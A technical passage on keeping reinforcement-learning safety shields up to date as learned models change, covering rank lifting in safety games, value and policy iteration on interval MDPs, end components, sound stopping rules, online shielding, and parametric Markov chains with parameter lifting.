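For a safety game, the backward search can produce the initial ranks with no extra computation. If it processes its queue in order of arrival, a state's rank is one more than the rank of the state that brought its count to zero.

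### What rank lifting costs

Each rank can rise at most n times before it becomes ∞, and each rise takes time proportional to the number of transitions into and out of that state, so any sequence of removals takes O(n · m) time in total. Chatterjee and Henzinger average this over m removals to get O(n) each. For each position where player 1 moves, their algorithm stores a list of the successors that give the current rank. As long as one of these successors remains, removing another transition changes no ranks and takes constant time. In the shield, each state-action pair gets such a list of its lowest-ranked outcomes.

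The idea comes from an algorithm Even and Shiloach published in 1981 for tracking connectivity in an undirected graph as edges are deleted. It stores each vertex's distance from a fixed vertex. Deleting an edge can only lengthen distances, and a vertex whose distance grows past the number of vertices is no longer connected to the fixed vertex. A safety game in which every state has only one action reduces to nearly the same problem, with the rank as the distance to the nearest bad state. When the agent can choose between actions, the formula for the rank also takes a maximum over those actions.

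Rank lifting averages O(n) per removal, compared with O(m) for solving the game again, if the system updates the shield after every removal. Solving from scratch after each of D updates takes about D · m steps, so the n · m bound for rank lifting is smaller only when there are more updates than states. A training run that computes 40 shields for a model with 100,000 states is far from that point, so lifting has no advantage there in the worst case. It can still be much faster in practice, because most changes affect few ranks.

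The update can be slow when states keep each other safe. If p and q belong to a model with 10,000 states that are not bad, their ranks climb past each other in steps of two, from 3 and 4 up to 10,001, so the update needs about 10,000 lifts for just two states. Lowering the maximum finite rank prevents this. After a removal, every state that still loses was already in the old L, and the finite ranks have no gaps, so any rank above the number of states in the old L that are not bad means a win. If p and q are the only such states, the maximum is 2, whatever the size of the model.

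The lower limit does not help if L is large. Suppose a corridor of 10,000 states ends in a state where the agent can only stay, and staying there may cause a fall. The ranks run from 1 at the end of the corridor to 10,000 at its start. When the data rule out the fall, the whole corridor becomes safe. But the last state's rank rises by one at a time, and if the update raises the states behind it each time, the update makes about 50 million lifts.

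In such cases, solving L again is better. Because the old W remains winning, the update can leave it unchanged, reset the counts and marks of the states in L, and run the backward search only inside L. In the corridor, transitions no longer lead to a bad state, so the search stops at once and all 10,000 states are safe. The same happens with p and q. The update takes time linear in the number of transitions that touch L.

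The system must then recheck actions that lead from W into L, since a few may now be safe. If it stores how many of each action's outcomes lie in L, instead of a simple mark, it can update these counts as states leave L and permit an action when its count reaches zero.

The same methods cover changes in what the agent can do. If an action becomes unavailable, for instance because a motor fails, the update uses the counts, as it does for an added outcome. If the agent gains an action, ranks can only rise, so lifting applies.

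### Rank lifting with a learned model of a robot

Sağlam and colleagues combined rank lifting with a model learned from data. They make the assumptions described earlier, a known noise range and a known limit on how fast the system's behaviour changes with position (its Lipschitz constant). The results are guaranteed to be sound as long as neither value is underestimated, but overestimates make them more cautious.

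Their requirement is repeated reachability, which is richer than safety. In the main experiment, a robot has to visit a goal area again and again while avoiding obstacles, so a robot that stays in a safe corner fails. For each grid cell and control input, a safety shield needs only the set of cells that the robot might reach. For repeated reachability, the model also needs the set of cells that the robot will certainly reach at some point if it keeps using that input there.

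Each new sample can only shrink the set of cells that the robot might reach. Sağlam and colleagues also prove that the set of cells the robot will certainly reach can only grow, and that every state that was winning before the new sample stays winning if it is still part of the game. This second result makes the warm start valid. For a shield, new data only remove possible outcomes, as with nested confidence sets. The paper calculates ranks from the environment's side, so they rise as the controller's region grows. Handling events that must happen eventually required a new rank formula, and most of the mathematical work went into proving it correct.

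Lifting all ranks from zero would be too slow for the first solution, since each state may need as many lifts as there are grid cells and goal cells combined. The system instead solves the first game with a conventional solver, which computes winning sets by repeated set operations. Sağlam and colleagues prove that the order in which this solver finds the states gives exactly the ranks that lifting would have reached. The final ranks describe a strategy for the environment, so extracting a controller takes one more computation. A safety shield does not need this step, because its permitted sets follow directly from W.

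The experiment started with dense data in one part of the map and sparse data in five rooms. The robot then collected data room by room. After each room, the experiment compared the time to lift the old ranks with the time to solve the whole game again.

| Room | Rank lifting | Full recomputation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.69 s | 173.37 s | 9.3 |
| 2 | 14.86 s | 154.31 s | 10.4 |
| 3 | 11.72 s | 162.81 s | 13.9 |
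| 4 | 12.79 s | 139.54 s | 10.9 |
| 5 | 15.24 s | 79.10 s | 5.2 |

Both methods found the same winning region each time. Over the five rooms, lifting took 73 seconds and recomputation took 709. A second test added data for one small area in models of different sizes, and lifting was faster at every size. Both methods take polynomial time on these games, so the ratio between their running times can grow only polynomially with model size. Sağlam and colleagues are therefore wrong to call lifting exponentially faster for local changes.

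These results probably overstate what a safety shield would gain. New data from a single room change the game locally, which suits lifting. Recomputation also takes longer for repeated reachability than for safety. The fastest general method that Chatterjee and Henzinger give for repeated reachability takes O(n²) time, whereas a safety game can be solved in linear time. Sağlam and colleagues also used a solver they had written themselves as the competitor, because an existing tool was hard to connect and had no special optimizations for this kind of game.

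### Updates that add and remove outcomes

One batch of data can both remove transitions from the model and add new ones. Suppose we start from version 2 of the platforms, and new data rule out the fall when the agent stays on platform 2 but reveal a fall when it moves back. In the new model, the agent can visit platform 2 safely as long as it then stays there forever.

If the update handles the removal first, it passes through version 1, where every action looks safe, including the move back that can cause a fall. A shield computed from version 1 would therefore be dangerous. If the update handles the addition first, it passes through version 3, where both actions on platform 2 may cause a fall and W is {0, 1}. A shield computed from version 3 is too strict but sound, because version 3 contains every outcome in the new model. The update should therefore add first and remove second.

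The system should not always install the intermediate shield, though. That shield would leave an agent on platform 2 with no permitted action, although the final shield allows it to stay. If the second stage takes milliseconds, it is better to wait for the result. If it takes minutes, the system has to immediately block the move back.

A simple recheck is not enough in the second stage of this example. Staying on platform 2 leads only to platform 2, which is in L, so the recheck leaves it in L. With ranks, platform 2 starts at 1. After the removal, the formula gives 1 + 1 = 2, which exceeds the number of losing states that are not bad, so platform 2 returns to W.

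Before the second stage, the system must lower the ranks to reflect the added transitions. Suppose that p and q have both become safe, with rank ∞, and the agent then lands in the bad state from p. The true ranks are again 1 and 2. Lifting only raises ranks, so without this step the shield would keep permitting the fatal action in p. The system can lower the ranks safely by recomputing the rank of every state that the additions affect, from the lowest rank up. Setting the ranks of all states in L that are not bad to 1 is also correct, but it discards the earlier computation.

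No good bound on the total computation exists for sequences that mix removals and additions, because the theorems of Chatterjee and Henzinger cover only sequences of one kind. If a dangerous outcome at the end of the corridor keeps appearing and disappearing, all 10,000 states enter or leave W each time, and any method that stores W state by state has to rewrite them. *A Decremental Algorithm for Fair Büchi Games* (2024), an earlier paper by some of the robot study's researchers, offers heuristics for mixed changes.

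Learners that build their own states may also change those states between updates. If a learner splits a state in two and each copy keeps only some of the old outcomes, the environment gains no new options, so both copies can start from the old rank. Merging two states can add outcomes to either, so the ranks may have to fall. A learner that rebuilds its whole automaton from the data usually splits and merges states, and may rename them. Matching old states to new ones can then take as long as solving the new game.

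### When solving from scratch is faster

When outcomes are added, continuing the old search never takes much more work than starting again, because it reads the same lists, except those it has already read. Restarting is worth considering only for removals and mixed updates.

Small models don't need incremental methods. The largest environment of Brorholt and colleagues has 2,000 states. With four actions per state and three outcomes per action, it would have 24,000 transitions, which a linear-time search can process in a few milliseconds. Estimating the model and training the agent take far longer. A program that recomputes the region from scratch is also simpler, so it is less likely to contain errors.

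In a large model, the faster method depends on how many transitions change. If an update removes outcomes all over the map, as the first one after a long period of data collection might, lifting has to raise many ranks repeatedly, and a fresh search inside L is usually faster. If the new data concern one room out of a hundred, lifting is likely to be faster. A system can start with lifting, count the transitions it reads, and switch to the search once the count exceeds the number of transitions in L. This limits the total work to about twice that of the search alone.

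A very large model may have too many states to store a count and a rank for each one. Jacobs, Bloem and colleagues (2015), in *The First Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2014)*, compared programs that solve safety games given as circuits, where each state is one setting of the circuit's memory bits. A circuit with 40 memory bits has about 1.1 trillion states, so storing one byte per state would take more than a terabyte. Most of the competing tools stored whole sets of states as binary decision diagrams (BDDs), compact graphs that represent logical formulas. In each round, such a tool uses one operation to compute all the states from which the environment can force the play into the current losing set.

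This form still allows some reuse. After an addition, the rounds can start from the old losing set instead of the bad states. After a removal, they must start from the bad states again, but the tool can restrict each round to the old losing set, since no state outside it can become losing. This restriction does not always help, because the size of a BDD depends on the regularity of the set rather than the number of states, so a smaller set can have a larger diagram. Jacobs and colleagues describe growing diagrams as a known weakness of the approach and report that tools without variable reordering are usually not competitive.

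## Updating safety probabilities when estimates change

Most new data change only the estimated probabilities, not the graph. The winning region then stays the same, but the safety values change. A probabilistic shield compares these values with a threshold, so it may start blocking an action it used to allow, or the reverse. Recomputing every value is simple and often fast enough. In large models, reusing earlier results can save much of the computation, but some ways of reusing them produce wrong values.

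### Value iteration

The recursion for Vₖ and Qₖ in the first section is a form of value iteration, a standard method for MDPs that updates a table of values in rounds. A shield with a lookahead of h steps needs h rounds, and each round reads every transition once. With 24,000 transitions and a lookahead of 100 steps, this requires 2.4 million multiplications, which take a few milliseconds.

Suppose early data put the risk of falling at 0.10 when the agent moves back from platform 2 and at 0.20 when it stays there, and θ is 0.05. Round 1 gives platform 2 a safety probability of 0.90, the value of moving back. Round 2 gives the same value to moving from platform 1 to platform 2. This is below 1 − θ = 0.95, so the shield blocks the move. Further rounds change nothing, because an agent that gets back to platform 1 can stay safe from then on. When later data lower the estimated risk of moving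 back to 0.04, the same two rounds raise both values to 0.96, and the shield allows the move.

| Action | Value at risk 0.10 | Value at risk 0.04 | Change in the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform 0: stay | 1 | 1 | none |
| Platform 0: move to 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| Platform 1: move to 0 | 1 | 1 | none |
| Platform 1: move to 2 | 0.90 | 0.96 | blocked, then permitted |
| Platform 2: stay | 0.72 | 0.768 | below the threshold both times |
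| Platform 2: move back | 0.90 | 0.96 | left to the fallback rule, then permitted |

One new estimate has changed three of the six values and opened the way to platform 2.

### Finding the worst distribution

In an interval MDP, computing each Qₖ(s, a) also requires finding the worst distribution within the intervals. The adversary gives every next state its lower bound, then assigns the remaining probability to the worst states first. A program therefore sorts the next states by Vₖ₋₁ in every round, from lowest to highest, and assigns the remaining probability in that order.

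No other distribution gives the agent a lower average. If a distribution gave a good outcome more than its lower bound while a worse outcome was below its upper bound, shifting a little probability from the first to the second would lower the average. An optimistic shield uses the same procedure with the list reversed.

The order of the values can change from one round to the next. Suppose a step leads either to a wet tile, with probability between 0.3 and 0.6, or to the start of a bridge, with probability between 0.4 and 0.7. The wet tile has the value 0.98. With one step left, the bridge has the value 1 because its danger comes later, so the worst distribution is 0.6 for the tile and 0.4 for the bridge. With more steps left, the bridge's value drops to 0.92 and the worst distribution becomes 0.3 and 0.7, which gives 0.938. A program that kept the earlier distribution would get 0.956 and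 wrongly permit the step at θ = 0.05. The program can start from the old order, but it has to check that the values are still sorted.

The true probabilities do not change from step to step, so letting the adversary choose again in each round can make the robust value too low but never too high. With three outcomes per action, sorting takes very little time. For actions with many outcomes, Galesloot and colleagues mention bisection as an efficient alternative. Bisection can find the cutoff value below which outcomes get their upper bounds and above which they get their lower bounds. They also note that the model checkers PRISM and Storm support these worst-case computations directly. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates Storm's support for interval MDPs in a Python tutorial.

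### Which values need recomputing

With a finite lookahead, a changed estimate for action a in state s can affect the value of another state in round k only if the agent can reach s from that state within k − 1 steps. If the program has stored the values from every round of the last computation, it can reuse those that the change cannot affect. Storing them takes little memory, only 200,000 numbers for 2,000 states and 100 rounds.

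The saving depends on the lookahead. On a grid of 20 × 20 tiles where each action moves the agent to a neighbouring tile, a change near the centre affects one tile in round 1, five in round 2 and 61 in round 6. A lookahead of six steps therefore needs 146 new state values instead of 2,400. With a lookahead of 100 steps, the change can affect every tile from round 21 on, so the program saves a much smaller share of the work.

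The update can often stop sooner than the distances suggest, because changing the value of one action doesn't change the value of a state that also has a safe alternative. On platform 1, the value of moving to 2 rose from 0.90 to 0.96, but moving to 0 was the best action both before and after. The value of platform 1 therefore stayed at 1, and nothing that leads only to platform 1 needed a new value.

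A shield without a finite lookahead uses the probability of staying safe forever, and distance then limits nothing. Another structure helps, at least in some models. A strongly connected component is a largest possible set of states in which the agent can get from any state to any other. Once the agent has left a component it can never return, so a program can solve the components one at a time, beginning with those that lead nowhere else. Kwiatkowska, Parker and Qu (2011), in *Incremental Quantitative Verification for Markov Decision Processes*, use this order to update the probability of reaching given target states, which for a shield would be the bad ones:

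1. Mark each component that contains a changed probability.
2. Mark each component from which the agent can reach a marked one.
3. Keep the old values in all unmarked components.
4. Go through the marked components in order. If a component contains no changed probability and the states it leads to have kept their old values, keep its old values too.
5. Otherwise solve the component again, starting from zero.

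The method assumes that the graph stays the same, so it needs to compute the components only once. Kwiatkowska and colleagues tested it on models of communication protocols, not shields. They picked three states at random and changed the probabilities of one action in each.

| Model | States | Whole model at once | Component by component | Update after the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network address protocol | 2,288,771 | 1,768 s | 191 s | 24.2 s |
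| Consensus protocol | 2,259,817 | 1,085 s | 30.9 s | 14.0 s |
| Wireless network | 1,295,218 | 144 s | 16.4 s | 0.9 s |
| Consensus protocol | 729,337 | 74.1 s | 10.5 s | 0.2 s |
| Consensus protocol | 32,486 | 237 s | 11.1 s | 11.2 s |
| Consensus protocol | 24,678 | 112 s | 5.3 s | 0.03 s |

Kwiatkowska and colleagues report that updating gives speedups of up to 50 times, but the smallest model in the table had a larger speedup than that. The next smallest had none, although they write that updates were always faster. The two models are similar in size, so the difference in speedup probably comes from where the random changes fell. When a change falls in a component that most of the model leads to, the program has to solve nearly everything again.

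A shielded agent is likely to see smaller gains. After 1,000 episodes of 100 steps, it has 100,000 new observations, which have changed the estimates along all its usual routes, not just three. Many environments consist of a single large component. If an agent can walk back and forth across a gridworld, it can get from any safe tile to any other, so one changed tile marks them all for recomputation. The method suits environments that the agent passes through in one direction. On a one-way road of 100 steps, like those in the crossroads environment, each step is its own component, and a change at step 60 doesn't affect steps 61 to 100. Gains are also more likely when a trigger fires for a single action than at a scheduled update.

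### Ignoring tiny changes

Step 4 of the method rarely saves any work if it requires identical values, because a small change upstream slightly alters nearly every later value. Kwiatkowska and colleagues therefore prove that the test can tolerate small differences. If no probability inside a component has changed, and the values of all the states just outside it have moved by less than ε, then the values inside have also moved by less than ε. This holds because each value inside is an average of the values outside, weighted by the probability of leaving through each exit, and averaging cannot enlarge a difference.

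Errors can add up within a single update because the program compares its own values instead of the exact ones. Suppose it keeps the old values of component A, which should have moved by 0.9ε. Component B leads to A and contains a changed probability, so the program solves B again. The values in B move by 0.9ε, but they would have moved by 1.8ε with the correct values for A. A component that leads only to B then passes the test, and its old values are wrong by 1.8ε.

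Repeated updates can make the error even larger. If the values outside a component drift by 0.9ε in each of ten updates, each change is below ε, so the program keeps the old values inside, which can end up wrong by 9ε. To prevent this, the program can store the outside values it used when it last solved the component and compare new values with those. The error then stays below kε, where k is the largest number of components with kept values that the agent can pass through in one run. Since a kept value may be too high, a shield should require a safety value of at least 1 − θ + kε.

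### Starting from the old policy

Policy iteration, the main alternative to value iteration, computes the values of a fixed policy, switches to better actions wherever there are any, and repeats until no switch helps. In *Incremental Runtime Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2012) start policy iteration from the best policy for the previous model. The old policy carries over in every state that exists in both models and offers the same choices, so this method also works when the graph has changed.

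In the running example, the safest policy moves back from platform 2 at a risk of 0.10 and still does so at 0.04, so evaluating the old policy once gives the new values and no switch is needed. Even if a better policy exists, the values from this first evaluation never overstate how safe the agent can be under the new model, because the agent can achieve them by following the old policy. A system short of time could build a shield from them immediately and improve it later.

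Forejt and colleagues measured the total time over a series of similar models, with and without the old policy. Both versions solved each model component by component.

| Series | States in each model | New start | Old policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address protocol, larger | 3.0 to 5.8 million | 9,334 s | 4,218 s |
| Network address protocol, smaller | 32,000 to 496,000 | 49.7 s | 50.9 s |
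| Consensus protocol | 10,000 to 15,000 | 1,236 s | 900 s |
| FireWire bus protocol | 1.57 to 1.60 million | 174 s | 182 s |

The best case was about twice as fast, and two of these series took slightly longer. Policy iteration usually needs few rounds from any starting policy, which may be why starting from a good one saves so little time. Forejt and colleagues got larger speedups, up to a factor of ten, by reusing parts of the previous model while building the new one. A shield on a known graph can't gain this speedup because it doesn't rebuild the model and only updates the numbers in it.

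### When old values are a wrong starting point

With a finite lookahead of h steps, value iteration has to restart from V₀ = 1 in every state that is not bad whenever the model changes, because V₀ describes an agent with no steps left. The old Vₕ is probably close to the new one, but starting from it and running h rounds gives the probability of staying safe for 2h steps, the first half in the new model and the second half in the old one. This probability is never above the correct value, so the shield permits nothing it should block. But reusing the old values at every update keeps lengthening the lookahead, and the agent lost most of its reward this way in the gravity environment.

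Without a finite lookahead, the values must satisfy V(s) = maxₐ Σ T(s, a, s′) · V(s′) in every state that is not bad, with V = 0 in the bad ones. These equations can have many solutions, including V = 0 everywhere. The true safety probabilities are the largest solution, and iteration from V = 1 converges down to it. Iteration from lower values can stop at a smaller solution.

In the platforms example with a risk of 0.10 for moving back, platform 2 has the value 0.90. New data then rule out a fall when the agent stays there, so it can stay forever and the true value is 1. Starting from the old values, moving back gives 0.90, and staying also gives 0.90 because it leads to platform 2 itself. The values therefore don't change in any round, and the shield keeps blocking the move from platform 1 to platform 2. Policy iteration from the old policy also stops at 0.90, because staying looks no better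 than moving back.

The cause is an end component, a set of states in which the agent can move around or stay put forever with no chance of leaving. The values of these states can depend on each other, so a wrong value can persist through updates. The same problem arose in the previous section, *Updating the winning region*, with groups of states whose safety depends on each other.

For a shield that only has to keep the agent out of bad states, the program solves the problem by computing the winning region W from the graph and fixing the value of its states at 1. Any end component without bad states lies inside W, since the agent can stay in it forever. No such component remains outside W, so whatever the agent does, it ends up in W or in a bad state. *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators* (2025) states the general result that without end components the equations have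 a single solution, and iteration reaches it from any starting values. The program can reuse W for every later update as long as the graph stays the same. If the graph has changed, the program has to update W before it reuses any values.

An interval MDP also needs every interval to have a positive lower bound, because the adversary can otherwise remove an outcome and may create a new end component. Galesloot and colleagues keep every lower bound above a small positive constant, so all distributions within the intervals have the same graph.

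### When the error is dangerous

In a shield that only avoids bad states, a wrong starting point makes the computed safety probabilities too low, and the shield blocks too much. Galesloot and colleagues instead require the agent to reach a target state without first entering an unsafe one. An agent that stays safe forever but never reaches the target has failed, so the true probabilities are the smallest solution of the equations. Starting too high can therefore leave the computed probabilities too high.

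Suppose an agent in front of a bridge can either wait or cross. Crossing reaches the target with probability 0.97 and otherwise ends in a fall. New data lower this probability to 0.90. If the program starts from the old values, waiting keeps the value 0.97 because it leads back to the same state, so the state's estimated value stays at 0.97. With θ = 0.05, the shield permits every action leading to the bridge, although the true chance of success there is 0.90. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) gives an even simpler case, in which an upper estimate stays at 1 forever although the true value is 1/2.

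The remedy is to merge each end component into a single state that keeps only the actions that can lead out. In front of the bridge, this removes waiting and leaves only crossing, so the value drops to 0.90 in the first round. Kwiatkowska and colleagues merge the end components before solving anything. End components depend only on the graph, so the merged model can be reused until the graph changes.

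### Knowing when to stop

Iteration can stop too early even when the equations for the risk have only one solution. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe the common rule, which ends the iteration when every value has changed by less than a fixed amount in a round. Suppose each step along a ledge ends in a fall with probability 0.001, reaches safe ground with probability 0.009, and otherwise leaves the agent on the ledge. The true risk of falling is 0.001/0.010, or 10%. Iteration from a risk of zero gives 0.001 after one round and 0.00199 after two. With a limit of 0.001, the program stops there and reports a risk of 0.2%. A shield that tolerates a risk of 5% would then permit the action, although its true risk is 10%.

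Quatmann and Katoen (2018) warn in *Sound Value Iteration* that this method, which approaches the answer from one side, can give significantly wrong results. The usual safeguard is to iterate a lower and an upper bound together. For the ledge, the lower bound on the risk starts at 0 and the upper bound at 1. After k rounds, the true risk lies between 0.1 · (1 − 0.99ᵏ) and 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.99ᵏ. A shield only has to determine which side of θ the risk is on, so the bounds don't have to meet. The lower bound passes 5% after 69 rounds, and the program can block the action then.

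If the model contains end components, the lower and upper bounds may never meet. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) explains that merging the end components restores the guarantee that the bounds converge. Quatmann and Katoen developed a variant that computes its own bounds as it runs, so it needs no starting values, and it converged faster on many of their benchmarks.

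The old values can serve as one of the two starting bounds if the designer knows whether they lie above or below the new values. If the confidence sets are nested, robust safety values never fall, so the old risk is an upper bound on the new risk. This reduces the number of rounds only modestly, because the error shrinks by a constant factor in each round. On the ledge, that factor is 0.99, so reducing the error from 0.9 to 0.0001 takes 906 rounds, and starting from 0.01 still takes 459.

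If the designer does not know whether the old values are too high or too low, the program can check that one worst-case step of the recursion does not raise any of them, which is the test Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use for their table of risks. The test works for values from any source, including old values, rounded values and values from an interrupted computation. The ledge's value of 0.00199 fails because one more step raises it to 0.00297. The upper bound passes in every round, so a system that runs out of time can install a shield built from it. That shield may be too strict, but it never understates the risk.

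### Computing only what the agent needs next

All these methods maintain values for the whole model. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, compute a shield only for the agent's next decision. Their method applies where the agent does not have to decide at every step. For instance, a service robot in a corridor has nothing to decide until it reaches the end, so the system can compute the shield on the way.

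Könighofer and colleagues tested the method on a version of the computer game Snake with two players. The agent's snake chooses a direction only at crossings. While it moves along a corridor, the system does the following:

1. Find all the positions that the game could be in when the snake reaches the next crossing, given a probabilistic model of the opponent.
2. Add all the positions that could follow within the next h turns.
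3. For each corridor that leaves the crossing, compute the lowest achievable probability of a collision within those h turns.
4. Compare these risks with the safest corridor's risk and block the corridors that are too dangerous by comparison.

Each position in this small model includes the number of turns since the start, so the game never returns to the same state. One backward pass therefore gives the exact values, and the solution is unique. The method also works with a fixed threshold. If no corridor meets it, the shield falls back to the safest one.

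When the opponent chooses a direction while the agent is still in the corridor, the system can update the risks by looking up the values it has already computed for the new state, since none of the probabilities have changed. If new data changed an estimate at that moment, the stored risks would be outdated for any position from which the game could reach the changed transition.

Könighofer and colleagues timed 200 computations for each lookahead from 10 to 29 turns. Computation time grew exponentially with the lookahead. Up to 17 turns, every computation took less than a second. At 20 turns, the average was still below one second and the longest took about three, and near 30 turns the average exceeded ten seconds. The length of the snakes made little difference, although the number of possible positions in the whole game grows exponentially with it. Könighofer and colleagues cite an earlier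 shield for a similar game that took about six hours to compute in advance on a standard laptop, for all positions with a lookahead of 10 turns. The comparison is rough because the games and computers differ.

For a learned model, this approach needs no recomputation schedule, because each computation can use the latest estimates. Könighofer and colleagues suggest it for changing or unknown environments, but in their experiments the system had a model of the opponent from the start. Computation time is also unbounded, so the agent must be able to wait if the shield is not ready. If the agent has to decide at every step, there is almost no time between decisions, and the number of positions to examine grows very quickly. In a model with 2,000 states, the agent might reach nearly every state within a lookahead of 100 steps, so computing the whole shield would take about as long as this approach.

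An agent trained with a shield still needs the shield after training, because the agent has had little reason to learn which moves are dangerous. In one experiment, Könighofer and colleagues trained agents for 270,000 steps and let each play 1,000 games. Without a shield during play, the agent trained without one won 870 games and the agent trained with one won 698. With a shield during play, they won 913 and 906 respectively. The system therefore needs time for these computations at every decision for as long as the agent is in use.

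## Preparing shields in advance for many possible models

Every method so far starts computing when new data arrive. A designer can also do much of the work before the agent starts acting, by solving the model once for all possible values of its unknown probabilities. The simplest way is to leave those probabilities as symbols.

### The safety probability as a formula

Suppose an agent has to cross an icy gap. Each attempt succeeds with probability p, ends in a fall with probability q, and otherwise leaves the agent where it was, to try again. The probability that it eventually crosses is p + (1 − p − q)p + (1 − p − q)²p + …, which equals p/(p + q).

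With p = 0.6 and q = 0.02, the formula p/(p + q) gives 0.968. If new data raise q to 0.04, it gives 0.9375. With θ = 0.05, the shield permits the attempt when q = 0.02 and blocks it when q = 0.04. The update takes one addition and one division, without solving a model.

A parametric Markov chain is an MDP with only one action per state, in which the transition probabilities may contain symbols. A program can find the formula for any such chain by removing its states one at a time, a method called state elimination:

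1. Pick a state s other than the start, the safe end states and the bad states. Let l be the probability that s leads back to itself.
2. For every transition into s with probability x and every transition from s to another state t with probability y, add x · y/(1 − l) to the direct transition from the first state to t.
3. Delete s and repeat until no such states remain.

At the gap, l is 1 − p − q, so dividing by 1 − l produces the p + q in the formula. The result is always a rational function, meaning a ratio of two polynomials.

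The method goes back to Daws (2004). *Accelerated Model Checking of Parametric Markov Chains* (2018) describes how he treated a parametric Markov chain as an automaton, computed a regular expression for its paths, and turned that expression into a rational function. The regular expression can become extremely long, so the PARAM tool of Hahn, Hermanns and Zhang skips it and keeps the rational functions directly on the transitions, as the *Roadmap Document on Stochastic Analysis* (2012) explains. Filieri, Ghezzi and Tamburrelli (2011) proposed computing such formulas at design time, so that a running system only has to insert its latest measurements. Storm also supports parametric models.

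The formula also works with intervals. The crossing gets safer as p rises and riskier as q rises, so the worst case is the lowest p with the highest q. If p lies between 0.55 and 0.65 and q between 0.01 and 0.03, the worst case is 0.55/0.58, or 0.948, which is below the 0.95 threshold, so a robust shield blocks the attempt. Once the data narrow the intervals to 0.58–0.62 and 0.015–0.025, the worst case rises to 0.959 and the shield permits the attempt. The designer can instead check whether q is at most p/19, which is equivalent to p/(p + q) ≥ 0.95.

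### Where the formulas stop working

Formulas can grow very quickly with the number of parameters. Suppose the agent has to cross 20 gaps in a row, each with its own p and q. The probability of crossing them all is a product of 20 fractions, which a program can evaluate in 59 operations. If the program multiplies out the denominator, it gets more than a million terms (2²⁰). *Accelerating Parametric Probabilistic Verification* (2013) reports that efficiency depends strongly on how a program represents the functions and on the order in which it eliminates states. Eliminating a state with 100 predecessors and 100 successors can create up to 10,000 new transitions, while eliminating a state with one of each creates a single transition.

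Later work tried to shrink the formulas and simplify the arithmetic. *Accelerated Model Checking of Parametric Markov Chains* stores the formulas as graphs in which repeated parts appear only once. *Parametric Markov Chains* (Hutschenreiter, Baier and Klein, 2017) solves the equations with a form of Gaussian elimination that avoids fractions in the intermediate steps, and improves on existing programs.

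A further difficulty is that the agent can choose between actions, so the safety value is the maximum over all policies, each with its own formula. For 400 states with four actions, the number of policies that pick one fixed action per state has 241 digits. A practical alternative is to fix one cautious policy and derive, for each action, a formula for the probability of staying safe if the agent takes that action and then follows the cautious policy. The agent can do at least this well, so the formula never overstates how safe an action is. However, the shield may block too many actions when new estimates make another policy safer.

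A formula also depends on the graph. Suppose the agent discovers that it can slide sideways from the edge of the gap onto a wet tile, with probability r, and that it survives from there with probability w. The correct formula is now (p + rw)/(p + q + r). With p = 0.6, q = 0.02, r = 0.05 and w = 0.5, this gives 0.933. The old formula still gives 0.968, so the shield permits a move that it should block. *Incremental Verification of Parametric and Reconfigurable Markov Chains* (2018) presents an algorithm that recomputes the formula with much less computation when the structure of a chain changes. Alternatively, the designer can include a parameter like r from the start for every transition that seems possible, with the value zero, but the formula then has more parameters.

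Setting a probability to zero does not always work, though. If moving back from platform 2 has risk b, the platform's value is 1 − b when staying there carries any risk, and 1 when staying carries none. A formula computed for a positive staying risk still gives 1 − b when that risk is set to zero.

### Checking whole regions of values

If a designer only needs to know whether an action is safe enough for every parameter value in a region, parameter lifting can check this without computing the formula. It replaces each unknown probability with a choice between the ends of its interval and lets an adversary choose. The result is an ordinary MDP, so a standard solver can compute bounds on the safety probability of every state. If the bounds are too loose to decide, the program splits the region and repeats the check on each piece.

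The bounds are loose when several states share a parameter. *Generalized Parameter Lifting* (Heck, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a chain that reaches its target with probability p(1 − p)q, where p lies between 0.3 and 0.6 and q between 0.6 and 0.7. For a shield, the target would be a bad state. The true maximum is 0.175, at p = 0.5 and q = 0.7, but the highest value at any corner of these ranges is 0.168. A shield that checked only the corners and tolerated a risk of 0.17 would therefore permit an action whose risk can reach 0.175.

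Lifting errs on the safe side. The adversary may use p = 0.6 in one state and p = 0.3 in another, which gives 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.294. Proving that the risk stays below 0.2 takes at least six checks. This is one way to do it with six:

| Range of p | Upper bound on the risk | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 to 0.60 | 0.294 | split |
| 0.30 to 0.40 | 0.196 | proved |
| 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.252 | split |
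| 0.40 to 0.47 | 0.197 | proved |
| 0.47 to 0.53 | 0.197 | proved |
| 0.53 to 0.60 | 0.197 | proved |

Halving every interval is impractical with many parameters, since 20 parameters give about a million pieces. Heck and colleagues rewrite the chain before lifting, so that steps with the same parameter become one. In the example, the two steps with p merge into one with probability p(1 − p), which lies between 0.21 and 0.25. A single check then gives 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175. With this change, they solved in seconds some test problems, with up to 100 parameters, that the standard method could not solve. Unlike standard lifting, their version doesn't require each transition probability to only rise or only fall as a parameter increases, and it allows the chain's graph to differ between parameter values in the region.

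A robust shield on an interval MDP is also too strict, because its adversary chooses transition probabilities separately in each state. If the designer knows that all icy tiles are alike, one parameter can describe them, and a visit to any tile improves its estimate. With ten visits to each of 400 tiles, separate Hoeffding intervals at an error probability of 0.001 have a half-width of 0.62, while one interval for all 4,000 visits has a half-width of 0.03. If the tiles actually differ, this narrow interval can be wrong for the most dangerous ones.

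Heck and colleagues study chains, in which nobody chooses. Van de Glind, Volk and Willemse (2026), in *Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability*, apply lifting to models with choices, in which the time between events is random too, as it is when machine parts fail. They distinguish four questions about a region of parameter values, and each has a use in shielding:

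| Question | Use for a shield |
|---|---|
| Is there a policy that is safe enough for some value? | If not, no shield can help anywhere in the region |
| Is every policy safe enough for some value, which may depend on the policy? | If not, some policy is too risky throughout the region |
| Is there one policy that is safe enough for all values? | A robust shield needs this |
| Is every policy safe enough for all values? | If so, the agent needs no shield in this region |

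Their program, built on Storm, first divides time into small steps. This division, rather than lifting, caused the main delays in their experiments because their error bound requires so many steps. If events happen at most once a second on average and the horizon is 100 seconds, an error of 0.001 requires about five million steps.

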